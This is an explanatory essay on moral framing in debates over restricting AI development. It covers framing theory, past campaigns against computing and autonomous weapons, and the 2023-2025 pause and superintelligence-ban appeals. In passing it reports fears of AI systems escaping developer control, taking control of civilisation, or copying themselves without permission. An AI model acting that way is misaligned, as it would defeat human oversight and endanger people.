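# Moral framing in the debate over restricting AI development

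## What is a moral frame, and what does restricting AI development mean?

The debate over restricting artificial intelligence (AI) development is about whether governments, or companies acting together, should limit which AI systems anyone may build or how fast they may build them. Part of the debate is practical, such as how a limit would affect economic growth, whether inspectors could detect cheating, and whether rival countries would follow. Much of it is moral. Supporters of restriction speak of lives at risk and of people who never agreed to bear the danger. Opponents speak of patients who will die while a cure is delayed, or of the freedom to do research. Moral framing means presenting the issue as a question of right and wrong, as these arguments do.

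### What each restriction would stop

"Restriction" is a broad term for any rule or agreement that limits which AI systems developers may build or how quickly they may build them. Proposals differ widely in what they would immediately stop developers from doing.

Mandatory safety standards stop the least development. They block only systems that fail the required tests and those that developers abandon because testing costs too much. Pacing, a term from 2026, means deliberately slowing frontier AI development (work on the most capable systems of the day) without stopping it. It puts no system off limits but delays the next one, perhaps through an agreement among developers to leave more months for testing between generations.

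A pause, or moratorium, halts some AI development for a set time or until stated conditions are met. Developers cannot start the work it covers, but people can usually keep using existing systems. Unlike a six-month pause, one that lasts until someone proves the systems safe may never end, if nobody can produce the proof.

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that surpasses humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. A superintelligence ban would make it illegal to develop one and leave other AI development lawful. The ban may be the most drastic option in the long run, but at first it could stop less than a pause would, because a pause might also halt companies' current projects that fall short of superintelligence.

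A ban also requires legislators to describe something that does not exist yet. One workaround is a computing threshold, which prohibits training a model (adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well) with more than a certain number of arithmetic operations. Regulators already use such thresholds for milder purposes. The European Union's threshold for a general-purpose AI model is 10^23 operations, according to *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026). The count is only a proxy for what a system can do, since better methods get more capability out of the same computation.

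### What a frame does

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that selects some aspects of it and makes them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, argued that communicators use frames to do up to four things: define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass moral judgement and recommend a remedy. His example is the cold-war frame in American news. Journalists who used it presented certain foreign events, such as civil wars, as problems, traced them to communist rebels, condemned the rebels for atheistic aggression and recommended American support for the other side.

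Not every frame contains all four elements, and what a speaker leaves out can matter as much as what they include. According to Entman, American news before the 1991 Gulf War presented only two remedies, war now or sanctions now with war probably later. It left out negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so critics who favoured negotiation had trouble getting a hearing. A text on AI that presents only a choice between a total ban and an all-out race similarly leaves out standards and pacing.

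The choice of cause does much to settle the choice of remedy. Smith, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities*, used Entman's four functions to code 28 public texts (news, opinion pieces, think-tank reports) and set them beside a review of 91 research papers. The public texts traced harm from generative AI to historical and systemic forces. The papers mostly traced it no further back than the dataset, and recommended technical reform. Both groups of writers were concerned about harm to the same people, but a better dataset would satisfy only those who had blamed the dataset. (The public sample is small, and the researchers chose it themselves, so the contrast is more of an illustration than a measurement.)

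A *moral* frame presents the issue as one of right and wrong, and not only of cost, feasibility or taste. Saying that a pause would abandon the sick frames the issue morally, while saying that it would cost too much frames it in another way. Talk of "safety" is harder to classify. Wilfley and colleagues searched 424 articles published between 2015 and mid-2025 on the website of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Only 16 of them contained "ethics" or a related word. In 2024 the articles used "ethics" 7 times, "risk" 386 times and "safe" or "safety" 687 times. Wilfley and colleagues conclude that the company speaks of safety and risk without taking up the ethical frameworks of academics and advocates. That seems right about the vocabulary, but word counts don't measure how much moral judgement the safety talk carries, because "this could kill people" is a moral reason to most readers even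 when a risk manager writes it.

Sociologists, by contrast, studied framing to explain how movements get people to join and act. Benford and Snow (2000), in *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, divide this work into three tasks. Activists have to say what is wrong and who is to blame (diagnostic framing), what to do about it (prognostic framing), and why anyone should take part (motivational framing). Entman's problem and cause both fall under diagnostic framing, and his remedy falls under prognostic framing. Moral judgement is part of both the blame and the call to act, where it becomes a duty, but it is not a separate task. Entman's scheme does not cover the call to act, so a study of campaigns needs both schemes.

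The American campaign for nuclear disarmament in the 1980s shows how these tasks can conflict. Peace groups agreed that nuclear war was the problem but disagreed bitterly about its cause, variously blaming a general decline in morality, runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism, an outdated system of states, and one or both superpowers. As Benford and Snow point out, a diagnosis narrows the range of remedies that look reasonable, so a dispute about causes is also about what to demand. Activists also found that the more they stressed how severe and urgent the threat was, the less they believed they could do anything about it. They got around this by appealing to a duty to do what is right, whatever the odds. This finding comes from one movement and may not apply to others, but any campaign that tells people they may all die soon runs the same risk.

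### Other words or other facts

Researchers use "framing" for two quite different things, and the difference decides what an experiment can show.

Equivalence framing describes the same facts in different words. The classic case is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Entman retells. Participants read that a disease would kill 600 people unless the government acted. Under Programme A, 200 people would be saved. Under Programme B, there was a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two percent chose A. Another group read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent of this group chose the certain option. Saving 200 of 600 is the same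 outcome as losing 400 of 600, and the gamble also saves 200 on average (600 × 1/3), so only the wording can explain the reversal.

Emphasis framing changes which facts or considerations are stressed. Entman's example comes from surveys about AIDS. A majority supported the rights of people with the disease when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. The two questions gave respondents different reasons to consider, rather than the same reason in different words.

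Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar (2016), in *The End of Framing as we Know it*, think that the broad use of "framing" has done damage. If two texts contain different arguments and readers of one end up more favourable, the cause may be that its argument was better. That is ordinary persuasion, and calling it a framing effect adds nothing. They trace the looseness partly to Entman's definition, which had nearly 1,500 citations when they wrote, and they want researchers to specify which kind of framing they mean instead of using the word alone. They also expect true framing effects to be less consistent than the literature suggests, because a way of presenting information should work only on people who already have a mental pattern that it fits.

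Their objection applies fully to AI. Describing the same risk as "a one in ten chance of disaster" or "a nine in ten chance of no disaster" would be equivalence framing, but nearly all of the moral framing in the debate is emphasis framing. One writer talks about extinction and another about artists' livelihoods, and these are different claims about the world. So if an experiment finds that the extinction text raises support for a pause, we know that the text as a whole moved people, but not whether they responded to its moral wording or to the news that some scientists fear extinction.

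### Frames and arguments

A moral frame is not yet a moral argument. "They are playing God" is a frame with a judgement in it, and it may move an audience, but it contains no premises that anyone could check. Compare this:

- It is wrong to expose people to a serious risk of death without their consent.
- Training this system exposes people to a serious risk of death, and they have not consented.
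- So it is wrong to train this system.

The argument is valid, which means that its conclusion must be true if its premises are. An opponent can still deny either premise, for example by arguing that the risk is not serious or that people accept comparable risks from other industries through their elected governments. The argument remains valid whether a philosopher puts it in a journal, a protester shouts it outside an office, or a company lawyer restates it in terms of liability.

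Confusing these leads to two mistakes. The first is treating a frame's success with the public as evidence that the claim behind it is true. The second is dismissing a claim as "just framing" because the speaker chose alarming words, even though that choice doesn't show that the alarm is unwarranted.

### The moral vocabularies

People who give moral reasons about a new technology mostly use a few kinds of argument, usually starting with its consequences. Kovacheff et al. describe consequentialist ethics as judging whether an action is right or wrong by its outcomes, not its means. Critics can then argue that the promised benefits are implausible, that the drawbacks outweigh them, or that they are not benefits at all. The last objection is rarer, but some deaf people opposed cochlear implants because they did not regard deafness as a harm that needed repair.

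Deontological ethics is the view that duties and rights determine whether an action is right or wrong, so some actions are wrong even when they have good results. Kovacheff et al. hold that most people think about morality this way. If so, a person who objects that AI companies never asked for consent may still object after hearing that the risk is small, because the objection was not about the size of the risk.

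Virtue ethics concerns character. In debates on technology, it usually takes the form of a charge of hubris, and the standard example is the sorcerer's apprentice. Enthusiasts can instead cite Prometheus as a hero and accuse the cautious of timidity. Justice concerns how benefits and burdens are distributed. An outcome can be good overall and still be unjust if one group gets the benefits while another bears the burdens.

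Moral foundations theory is a psychological theory that describes what people moralise, not what is right. *Values in Context*, by Teas, Hanson and colleagues, summarises it as holding that liberals emphasise harm and fairness, while conservatives emphasise group loyalty, authority and purity. Harm and fairness overlap with consequences and justice. The other three add to the list, and all of them are used in arguments about AI. Loyalty underlies the race frame, which presents AI development as a contest that one's own country or company has a duty to win. Someone who says that a machine companion degrades friendship is appealing to purity.

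Supporters and opponents of a restriction can use the same moral vocabulary. In 2004 Philip Bond, then US Under-Secretary of Commerce, told a workshop on nanotechnology that trying to halt progress in the field would be unethical because it might heal the sick and feed the hungry. He was using consequences to condemn a restriction, and opponents of restricting AI can make the same argument in almost the same words.

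### Moral conviction and moralisation

A speaker can frame an issue in moral terms without listeners coming to see it that way. Entman himself warned that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anyone. Psychologists describe a listener who does see the issue morally as having a moral conviction, an attitude that its holder experiences as a matter of right and wrong that binds everyone.

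Skitka, Hanson and colleagues (2021), in *The Psychology of Moral Conviction*, distinguish moral convictions from preferences and conventions. Preferences are matters of taste, and people easily tolerate tastes that differ from their own. Conventions are rules that hold within a group or on an authority's word, such as driving on the right in the United States and on the left in Britain. People see moral imperatives as applying everywhere, whatever the law says. For example, a reader who finds machine-written novels dull has a preference. A student who avoids chatbots because the school forbids them is following a convention, and will stop avoiding them when the rule changes. Someone who thinks building superintelligence would be wrong in any country, even if every parliament approved, has a moral conviction.

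These are differences of degree. A person can care intensely about something without seeing it as a moral issue, so strong feeling alone doesn't make an attitude moral. Skitka and colleagues report a meta-analysis of 21 issues in which people with stronger moral convictions were also more likely to regard their position as objectively true (a correlation of 0.50) and universally applicable (0.44). Researchers in this tradition ask people whether their own attitudes are moral, whereas moral foundations researchers decide in advance which concerns count as moral.

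Moralisation is the process by which a preference becomes a judgement of right and wrong. Rozin's *The Process of Moralization* (1999) describes it in both individuals and cultures, and lists its usual effects: governments pay more attention, people feel entitled to condemn others, and parents pass the attitude on more reliably. In the standard example, attitudes to smoking moved from a matter of taste towards a moral one over some fifty or sixty years. An issue may also start out quite unlike its later reputation. According to Skitka and colleagues, the first American restrictions on abortion had to do with medical licensing and with doctors who wanted to hold off competition from midwives. Feinberg, Kovacheff and colleagues, who study how people form such convictions, wrote that researchers knew very little about what starts the process.

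### One proposal in five frames

In this invented example, a legislature is considering a one-sentence bill: *No one may start a training run that uses more than 10^26 operations until this legislature votes to lift the halt.* That limit is a thousand times the European threshold mentioned above. Five supporters speak for the bill, with Entman's functions in brackets.

- Consequences: "A system trained above this line could slip out of its developers' control and kill a great many people (problem). Developers are scaling up faster than they learn to test what they have built (cause). No product justifies that danger (judgement). Halt the runs, so that testing can catch up (remedy)."
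- Duties and rights: "A few companies are exposing all of us to a danger that we never accepted (problem). Their executives decided this in private, and legislators let them (cause). Nobody may gamble with other people's lives without asking (judgement). Halt the runs, so that the public can decide (remedy)."
- Hubris: "People are trying to make a mind greater than their own, and they do not understand what they are making (problem). Vanity drives them (cause). This is arrogance (judgement). Halt the runs, and let them learn some restraint (remedy)."
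- Justice: "Bigger models enrich shareholders, while workers lose wages and towns near data centres pay more for power (problem). The owners keep the gains and pass on the costs (cause). That is unfair (judgement). Halt the runs, so that the owners have to bargain (remedy)."
- Purity: "Machines now imitate friendship, grief and prayer (problem). An industry has put human bonds up for sale (cause). Some things are sacred (judgement). Halt the runs, and keep the machines out of these parts of life (remedy)."

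All five would vote the same way, but they blame different people, and different concessions would win them over. The last column of the table gives an opponent's reply in the same vocabulary.

| Vocabulary | Who or what is to blame | What would meet the complaint without a halt | The same vocabulary against the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences | Developers who outrun their own tests | Tests that reliably catch dangerous systems | A halt delays medicines, and people die waiting |
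| Duties and rights | Executives, and legislators who let them decide | A public vote with power to refuse | The state may not forbid research without proof of harm |
| Hubris | The character of the builders | Hard to say; perhaps nothing | Officials are vain to think they can steer a whole technology |
| Justice | Owners who keep the gains | Compensation, taxes or shared ownership | A halt protects the firms that already have large models |
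| Purity | An industry that sells human bonds | Limits on what machines may be used for | Inquiry is sacred too, and forbidding it diminishes people |

The threshold suits some of these speakers much better than others. For the first, it is a reasonable proxy for danger if more computation does tend to bring more dangerous abilities. It is almost irrelevant to the fourth and fifth, because a model well below it can still take over a clerk's work or imitate a widow's dead husband, and the halt would leave that model on the market. The rights speaker might accept training if a vote approved it, but the consequences speaker would be appalled, because the physical danger would be unchanged. A government could probably draw the justice speaker out of the coalition by offering her a tax on data centres.

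All five speeches are emphasis frames. They make different factual claims about control, consent, motives, wages and prayer, and a listener could believe some and reject others. Isolating the effect of wording would require comparing sentences that state the same facts, such as "the law prohibits every run above 10^26 operations" and "the law permits every run up to 10^26 operations". Neither sentence gives a moral reason for the limit.

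## What did earlier campaigns say was wrong with computers and autonomous weapons?

Scientists were giving moral reasons for restraint in computing decades before anyone could propose a limit on training runs. One of the earliest to become widely known refused to share a paper but did not seek a law.

### The responsibility of the scientist

Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies* recounts that he developed a prototype of an automatic anti-aircraft gun during the Second World War. After the war, a researcher working on guided missiles at an aircraft company asked him for a copy of a wartime paper. Wiener refused, and the *Atlantic Monthly* printed his reply in January 1947.

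Wiener (1947), in *A Scientist Rebels*, argued that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki scientists could no longer assume that sharing information was innocent. He thought that guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately, and that spreading knowledge of a weapon made its use practically certain. He therefore held himself partly responsible for what others did with his ideas. This is an argument from duty about his own conduct. He did not ask the government to restrain anyone, and he attacked official secrecy, which he expected to make scientists irresponsible and eventually to kill science.

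Wiener admitted that the company could get the paper elsewhere, so his refusal was only a protest. In *Pure Science*, a column in the Trotskyist newspaper *Labor Action*, Fenwick (1947) called the refusal honourable but of limited use. A year later, in his book *Cybernetics*, Wiener conceded that if conscientious scientists suppressed their work, they would only leave the field to the most irresponsible engineers. He also tried to warn the people who would bear the consequences, and wrote to Walter Reuther (1949), the head of the American car workers' union, about what automatic machinery would do to factory workers.

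### Tasks that computers ought not to have

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote a simple conversation program called ELIZA in the 1960s. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist, and he was disturbed that people treated it as a sympathetic companion. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) was partly a response to that. According to RAND's review of the book, *A Computer and Its Man*, Weizenbaum claims that computers ought not to engage in certain activities and that people ought not to do certain kinds of research.

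The claim about activities does not depend on computers being bad at them. In a passage that Berry reproduces in *The Limits of Computation* (2023), Weizenbaum allows that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and that some of these may even be correct. They would still reach them "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, restated the book's theme as an informal argument:

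- It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons.
- Computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore the parts of experience that no language can describe.
- So it is wrong to have computers perform tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy for them.

The conclusion also requires the premise that giving such a task to something without full understanding treats the person concerned as less than whole. Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, saw a difficulty here, since we sometimes want to be treated as anonymous units, for example when we vote.

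In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) wrote that he saw no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer might attain. But he argued that a computer would learn about the world through experience unlike a human being's, so its intelligence would always be alien in some human affairs. In psychotherapy, he feared that patients who confided in such a machine would come to see themselves as mere objects. Showing that the treatment "cured" people would not answer his objection, because surgeons had said the same of lobotomy. He had also complained in 1972 that when a computer makes a decision, no human is responsible for it any longer, which leaves people no basis for challenging it.

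AI researchers attacked this at several points. McCarthy (1976), who ran Stanford's AI laboratory and had coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote in a draft review that Weizenbaum's view, taken literally, would rule out medicine and experimental biology, though he doubted that Weizenbaum meant it literally. Against the claim that computers must remain alien, McCarthy's *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976) cites people who are deaf and blind, whose experience differs greatly from other people's and who nevertheless arrive at a surprisingly similar view of the world. (The example is weaker than it looks, since such people still have human bodies and families.)

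McCarthy was more worried about who would enforce the moral judgement. Weizenbaum had called work on computer psychiatry obscene, and McCarthy argued that once people accept that a line of research is obscene, they start to ask how to prevent it. He believed that a movement for "technology assessment" was already seeking power of approval over science, and he asked how a poor graduate student could be sure of not being guilty of obscenity.

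Benjamin Kuipers (1976), in *Some Thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's Book*, agreed that an intelligent computer would be unsuitable as a judge or psychiatrist because of the enormous cultural gulf between it and its clients. He insisted that this was a technical judgement, not a moral one. The difference matters because a technical objection disappears if engineers fix the defect. Kuipers, who worked at MIT's AI laboratory, did share the concern about responsibility. Until someone could explain what it would mean for a computer to take responsibility, he wrote, a human had to answer for everything a machine did.

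In his *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg asked whether ELIZA's users were really confused, or whether many of them found the exchange useful while knowing that they were talking to themselves. He also asked whether researchers could show that machine therapy worked. Evidence that it did would not satisfy someone who thinks the machine's reasons are unacceptable even when its answers are right. But the fear that patients will come to see themselves as objects is a prediction that a trial could test.

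Lederberg doubted that Weizenbaum or anyone else could tell which innovations were dangerous. Weizenbaum had criticized research on speech recognition. He wrote that its chief sponsor saw it as a step towards a fully automated battlefield, and he expected governments to use it for snooping. Lederberg granted that it might make large-scale wiretapping irresistible, but said it might also free millions of office workers from typing up other people's words.

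### Giving up a line of research

Weizenbaum also wanted to stop research on recombinant DNA, in which biologists join genes from different organisms. His reason was that life should not be treated as an object, and he questioned whether anyone should have to explain this. Buchanan found that alarming, and asked how the public and its legislators could make informed decisions if scientists gave no reasons for stopping or continuing a line of work.

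The biologists had already stopped some of the work, but for a different reason. McCarthy noted that they were apparently worried only that something infectious might escape from the laboratory. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues had asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new toxin genes or new resistance to antibiotics, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. About 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, then met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what to do next.

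They decided to let most of the work resume. Researchers would take precautions in proportion to the estimated risk, using secure laboratories and bacterial strains too weak to survive outside them. A few experiments remained off limits, including the cloning of DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued similar guidelines for the research it funded, and it relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen. The organisers had deliberately left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda.

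People who want AI restricted often cite Asilomar as proof that scientists can stop themselves. It does show that, but the halt was short and covered only a few recognisable experiments in a small field that depended heavily on public money. The meeting is famous for the rules under which the work restarted. It is a better precedent for safety standards, or for a pause with clear conditions, than for a ban.

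In April 2000, Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in *Wired* magazine. He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, in which he included intelligent machines. Building a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and large facilities, but he argued that with these newer technologies, knowledge alone might be enough for a small group to cause mass destruction, and what they released could copy itself. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

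Joy based his moral case on the number of lives at risk, and his main precedent was the American decision in 1969 to give up biological weapons. The treaty that followed prohibits the weapons but lets researchers study the same microbes to make vaccines. Joy's proposal went further, because he wanted limits on the knowledge itself. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, replied that abandoning whole fields would sacrifice their benefits and drive the work underground, where nobody could supervise it. He accepted giving up specific things, such as nanotechnology designed to copy itself in the natural environment.

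### The case against killer robots

The largest of these campaigns concerns autonomous weapons. Once a human activates one, it selects and attacks a target without anyone approving the strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the operator may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where. A drone is not an autonomous weapon if a remote pilot selects the target and decides to attack, and an autonomous weapon need not use AI.

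A coalition of non-governmental organisations, including Human Rights Watch, launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London in April 2013. Its supporters have mostly relied on moral arguments about dignity, accountability and the danger of an arms race.

The argument from dignity is that a machine cannot understand what it means to take a life, so it should never decide to take one. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, made a version of this argument in 2013 when he called on countries to halt work on autonomous weapons. On this view, a soldier can recognise a target as a human being and hold his fire, while a machine only matches sensor readings to a profile. Weizenbaum had objected to computer judges in much the same way, and greater accuracy would not remove either objection.

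Opponents reply that war has never offered much dignity. An artillery shell can't recognise anyone's humanity, and the crew that fires it may never see the people it kills. Defenders of the argument can say that at least somebody chose where to aim the shell. Landmines are the hardest case for both sides, because nobody decides whom they will kill. Most countries have renounced anti-personnel mines, but mainly because the mines keep maiming civilians for years after a war, and only secondarily for any insult to the victims' dignity.

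The philosopher Robert Sparrow described the problem of accountability in a 2007 paper, also called *Killer Robots*. Suppose an autonomous weapon kills soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers did not intend this and may have warned that it could happen. The commander could not predict or control the weapon's choice. Punishing the machine would be pointless. Sparrow thought that fighting a war justly requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for such deaths, so it would be wrong to use a weapon when nobody can be.

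One possible answer is to make the commander liable for everything the weapon does after activation, as Kuipers wanted for computers in general. Sparrow considered this unfair to commanders, although people who choose to use an unpredictable weapon bear some responsibility for what it does. If such a liability rule could work, the accountability argument would support that rule at least as well as it supports a ban.

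The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published two open letters in 2015. The January letter only encouraged research into making AI reliable and beneficial. In the July letter, many AI and robotics researchers, along with Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". They accepted that replacing soldiers with robots could save those soldiers' lives, but warned that it would also make wars easier to start.

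The signatories' main argument was that if any major military power pressed ahead with autonomous weapons, an arms race would almost inevitably follow, and the weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Because autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear ones, need no costly or scarce raw materials, the signatories expected them to spread to terrorists, dictators and warlords. They also worried that a military race would turn the public against AI and deprive society of its benefits. This is an argument from consequences, and it depends on a forecast of how cheap the weapons will be and who will get them. It would apply even to a weapon that made no mistakes, because an accurate, inexpensive weapon would be useful to assassins.

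### Could machines fight more lawfully?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, gave the best-known reply to the campaign. He argued that machines might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers. A robot need not protect itself, so it can wait to be certain before it fires. It does not get frightened or angry, or want revenge. It could also combine information from many sensors faster than a human can, and report crimes it observed its own side commit.

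Arkin compared robots with soldiers as they actually behave. He cited a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect, and around a tenth admitted mistreating them. He concluded that there is a moral reason to develop machines if they would kill fewer innocent people.

This is a strong reply to the objection that robots will make more mistakes. But it relies on technology that did not exist when Arkin wrote, and some of what the law requires is difficult to program. Soldiers have to recognise an attempt to surrender, for example, and judge whether the likely harm to civilians is out of proportion to the military gain. Arkin acknowledged this and supported a moratorium until machines could meet the standard. Nobody who accepts the dignity argument could agree to lift the moratorium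 on those terms. Arkin also did little to answer the signatories of the July letter, since a warlord who buys the weapon can run it without the software that keeps it within the law.

### Polls and UN votes

In surveys, most people side with the campaign. The political scientist Charli Carpenter found in 2013 that 55 percent of Americans opposed autonomous weapons and 26 percent supported them. In December 2018, the polling company Ipsos surveyed people in 26 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and 61 percent were opposed. Asked why, two-thirds of the opponents agreed that the weapons would "cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill", and 54 percent chose the lack of accountability. They picked from a list that the sponsor had an interest in, so these figures don't show which reasons people would have given unprompted. The opposition may also be less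 firm than it looks. In experiments that Michael Horowitz published in 2016, Americans became more willing to develop the weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were doing so.

Governments have voted by large margins to discuss the problem. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) reports that the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and a second a year later by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. In the second resolution, governments adopted the campaign's arguments about an arms race and a lower threshold for conflict. A small number of states, notably the United States, vigorously opposed treaty negotiations, so governments did not order them.

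Fewer countries support a resolution when it covers weapons that the major powers already rely on. In the Assembly's 2025 session, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 167 countries voted for further exchanges on military AI and 5 voted against. Only 118 voted to demand human control over the command systems of nuclear weapons, while 44 abstained and 9 voted against, including the United States, Russia, Britain and France.

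Diplomats have held the main talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any of the 128 can block an agreement. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and the convention's review conference in Geneva that November was the last realistic chance to start work on one. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaigning organisations asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate. They warned of unlawful killings, algorithmic bias, weaker accountability and "existential dangers".

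They did not get the mandate. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries formally proposed negotiations, and about 100 states wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. Some delegations would not even accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

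The conference instead told a group of government experts to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) adds that the group may recommend making it legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, complained that states had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year", quoted in Alabama Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

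At the end of 2026, no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The laws of war still apply to them, including the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. Both the campaign and the International Committee of the Red Cross now want to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot adequately predict or control, and to restrict the rest.

### Employees and cities

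Some objectors had more immediate leverage than diplomats. In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used the company's software to help identify objects in drone footage. They wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war". Google answered that the software was not for offensive use, but that June it decided not to renew the contract and promised not to design AI for weapons. Like Wiener, the employees refused to contribute their own work, but they were harder to ignore because there were thousands of them and Google needed them. However, they won only a company policy, which Google was free to change, and it dropped the weapons promise in 2025.

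In May 2019 San Francisco became the first major American city to bar its own departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. Boston followed in 2020, and Portland, Oregon, extended its ban to private businesses in places open to the public. Campaigners argued that the technology was unjust, because researchers had found that commercial face-analysis systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. They also argued that it threatened liberty, because the police could use it to track anyone who walked down a street. More accurate software would weaken the first objection but strengthen the second. New Orleans, which had adopted a ban in 2020, loosened it in 2022 after a rise in violent crime.

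### Banning a use

Most of these campaigners objected to particular uses of computers, such as choosing whom to kill or scanning the faces in a crowd. A legislature can forbid such a use without knowing how capable the computer is. San Francisco's 2019 rule on facial recognition covers the software of that time and whatever has replaced it, and an inspector can check whether the police are using any of it.

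Defining a use is still hard. Diplomats have debated for more than a decade how much human control over a weapon is enough, and the software that identifies a truck for an analyst can also identify it for a missile. But the diplomats are arguing about how far to restrict conduct that everyone can picture. Joy's proposal identified no such conduct, and neither did the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's 2021 call for a moratorium on research that might create artificial suffering. A limit on capability also has to cover systems that nobody has built yet, and the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" included no test for which systems qualified.

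## How did the call for a pause become a call for a ban?

In March 2023, campaigners asked AI companies to halt some of their work for six months. In September 2026, legislators in London and Washington proposed making it a crime to build superintelligence, punishable by long prison sentences. A few people had wanted a ban from the beginning, but many others took about two and a half years to support one, for different reasons.

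### From six months to no end date

The Future of Life Institute, which had published the 2015 letter against autonomous weapons, also organised the first of these appeals. Its *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly, and proposed that developers and independent experts use the time to write shared safety rules. It added that society had already held back from other dangerous technologies, such as human cloning.

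To justify a pause, "Pause Giant AI Experiments" asked whether we should let machines spread propaganda, automate fulfilling jobs, outnumber and replace us, or take control of our civilisation. The body of the letter did not use the word "extinction". It did make an argument about consent, that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". But it gave the public no part in ending the pause. Outside experts would oversee the rules, which had to make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".

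The letter's influence depended on who had signed it. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 names on the first day, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the total passed 27,000 by early May. The Future of Life Institute (2023) stressed that many of the world's leading AI scientists supported the letter. It also admitted that somebody had maliciously added false names before the institute was ready to publish the letter.

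No company paused. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about superintelligence for about twenty years, refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short and wanted an indefinite halt. Other critics thought the letter distracted people from harms that AI was already causing.

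In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The AI researcher David Krueger had suggested using one sentence because he expected more people to agree to it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists. They could all sign because the statement didn't ask anyone to stop anything. Later campaigners used it mainly as evidence, since they could now cite the companies' own leaders on the risk of extinction.

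The Global Call for AI Red Lines (September 2025) returned to the older strategy of banning uses. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel peace laureate, announced it at the UN General Assembly. The signatories wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do. They left the choice to governments but suggested banning some uses of AI, such as designing biological weapons, mass surveillance and impersonating people, and some things a system does by itself, such as making copies of itself without permission. Days later Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected centralised international control of AI.

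On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only when scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and when the plan has "strong public buy-in". According to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), the first signatories included the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist.

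| Text | What it would restrict | Moral ground it states | Condition for lifting | Signatories | Outcome |
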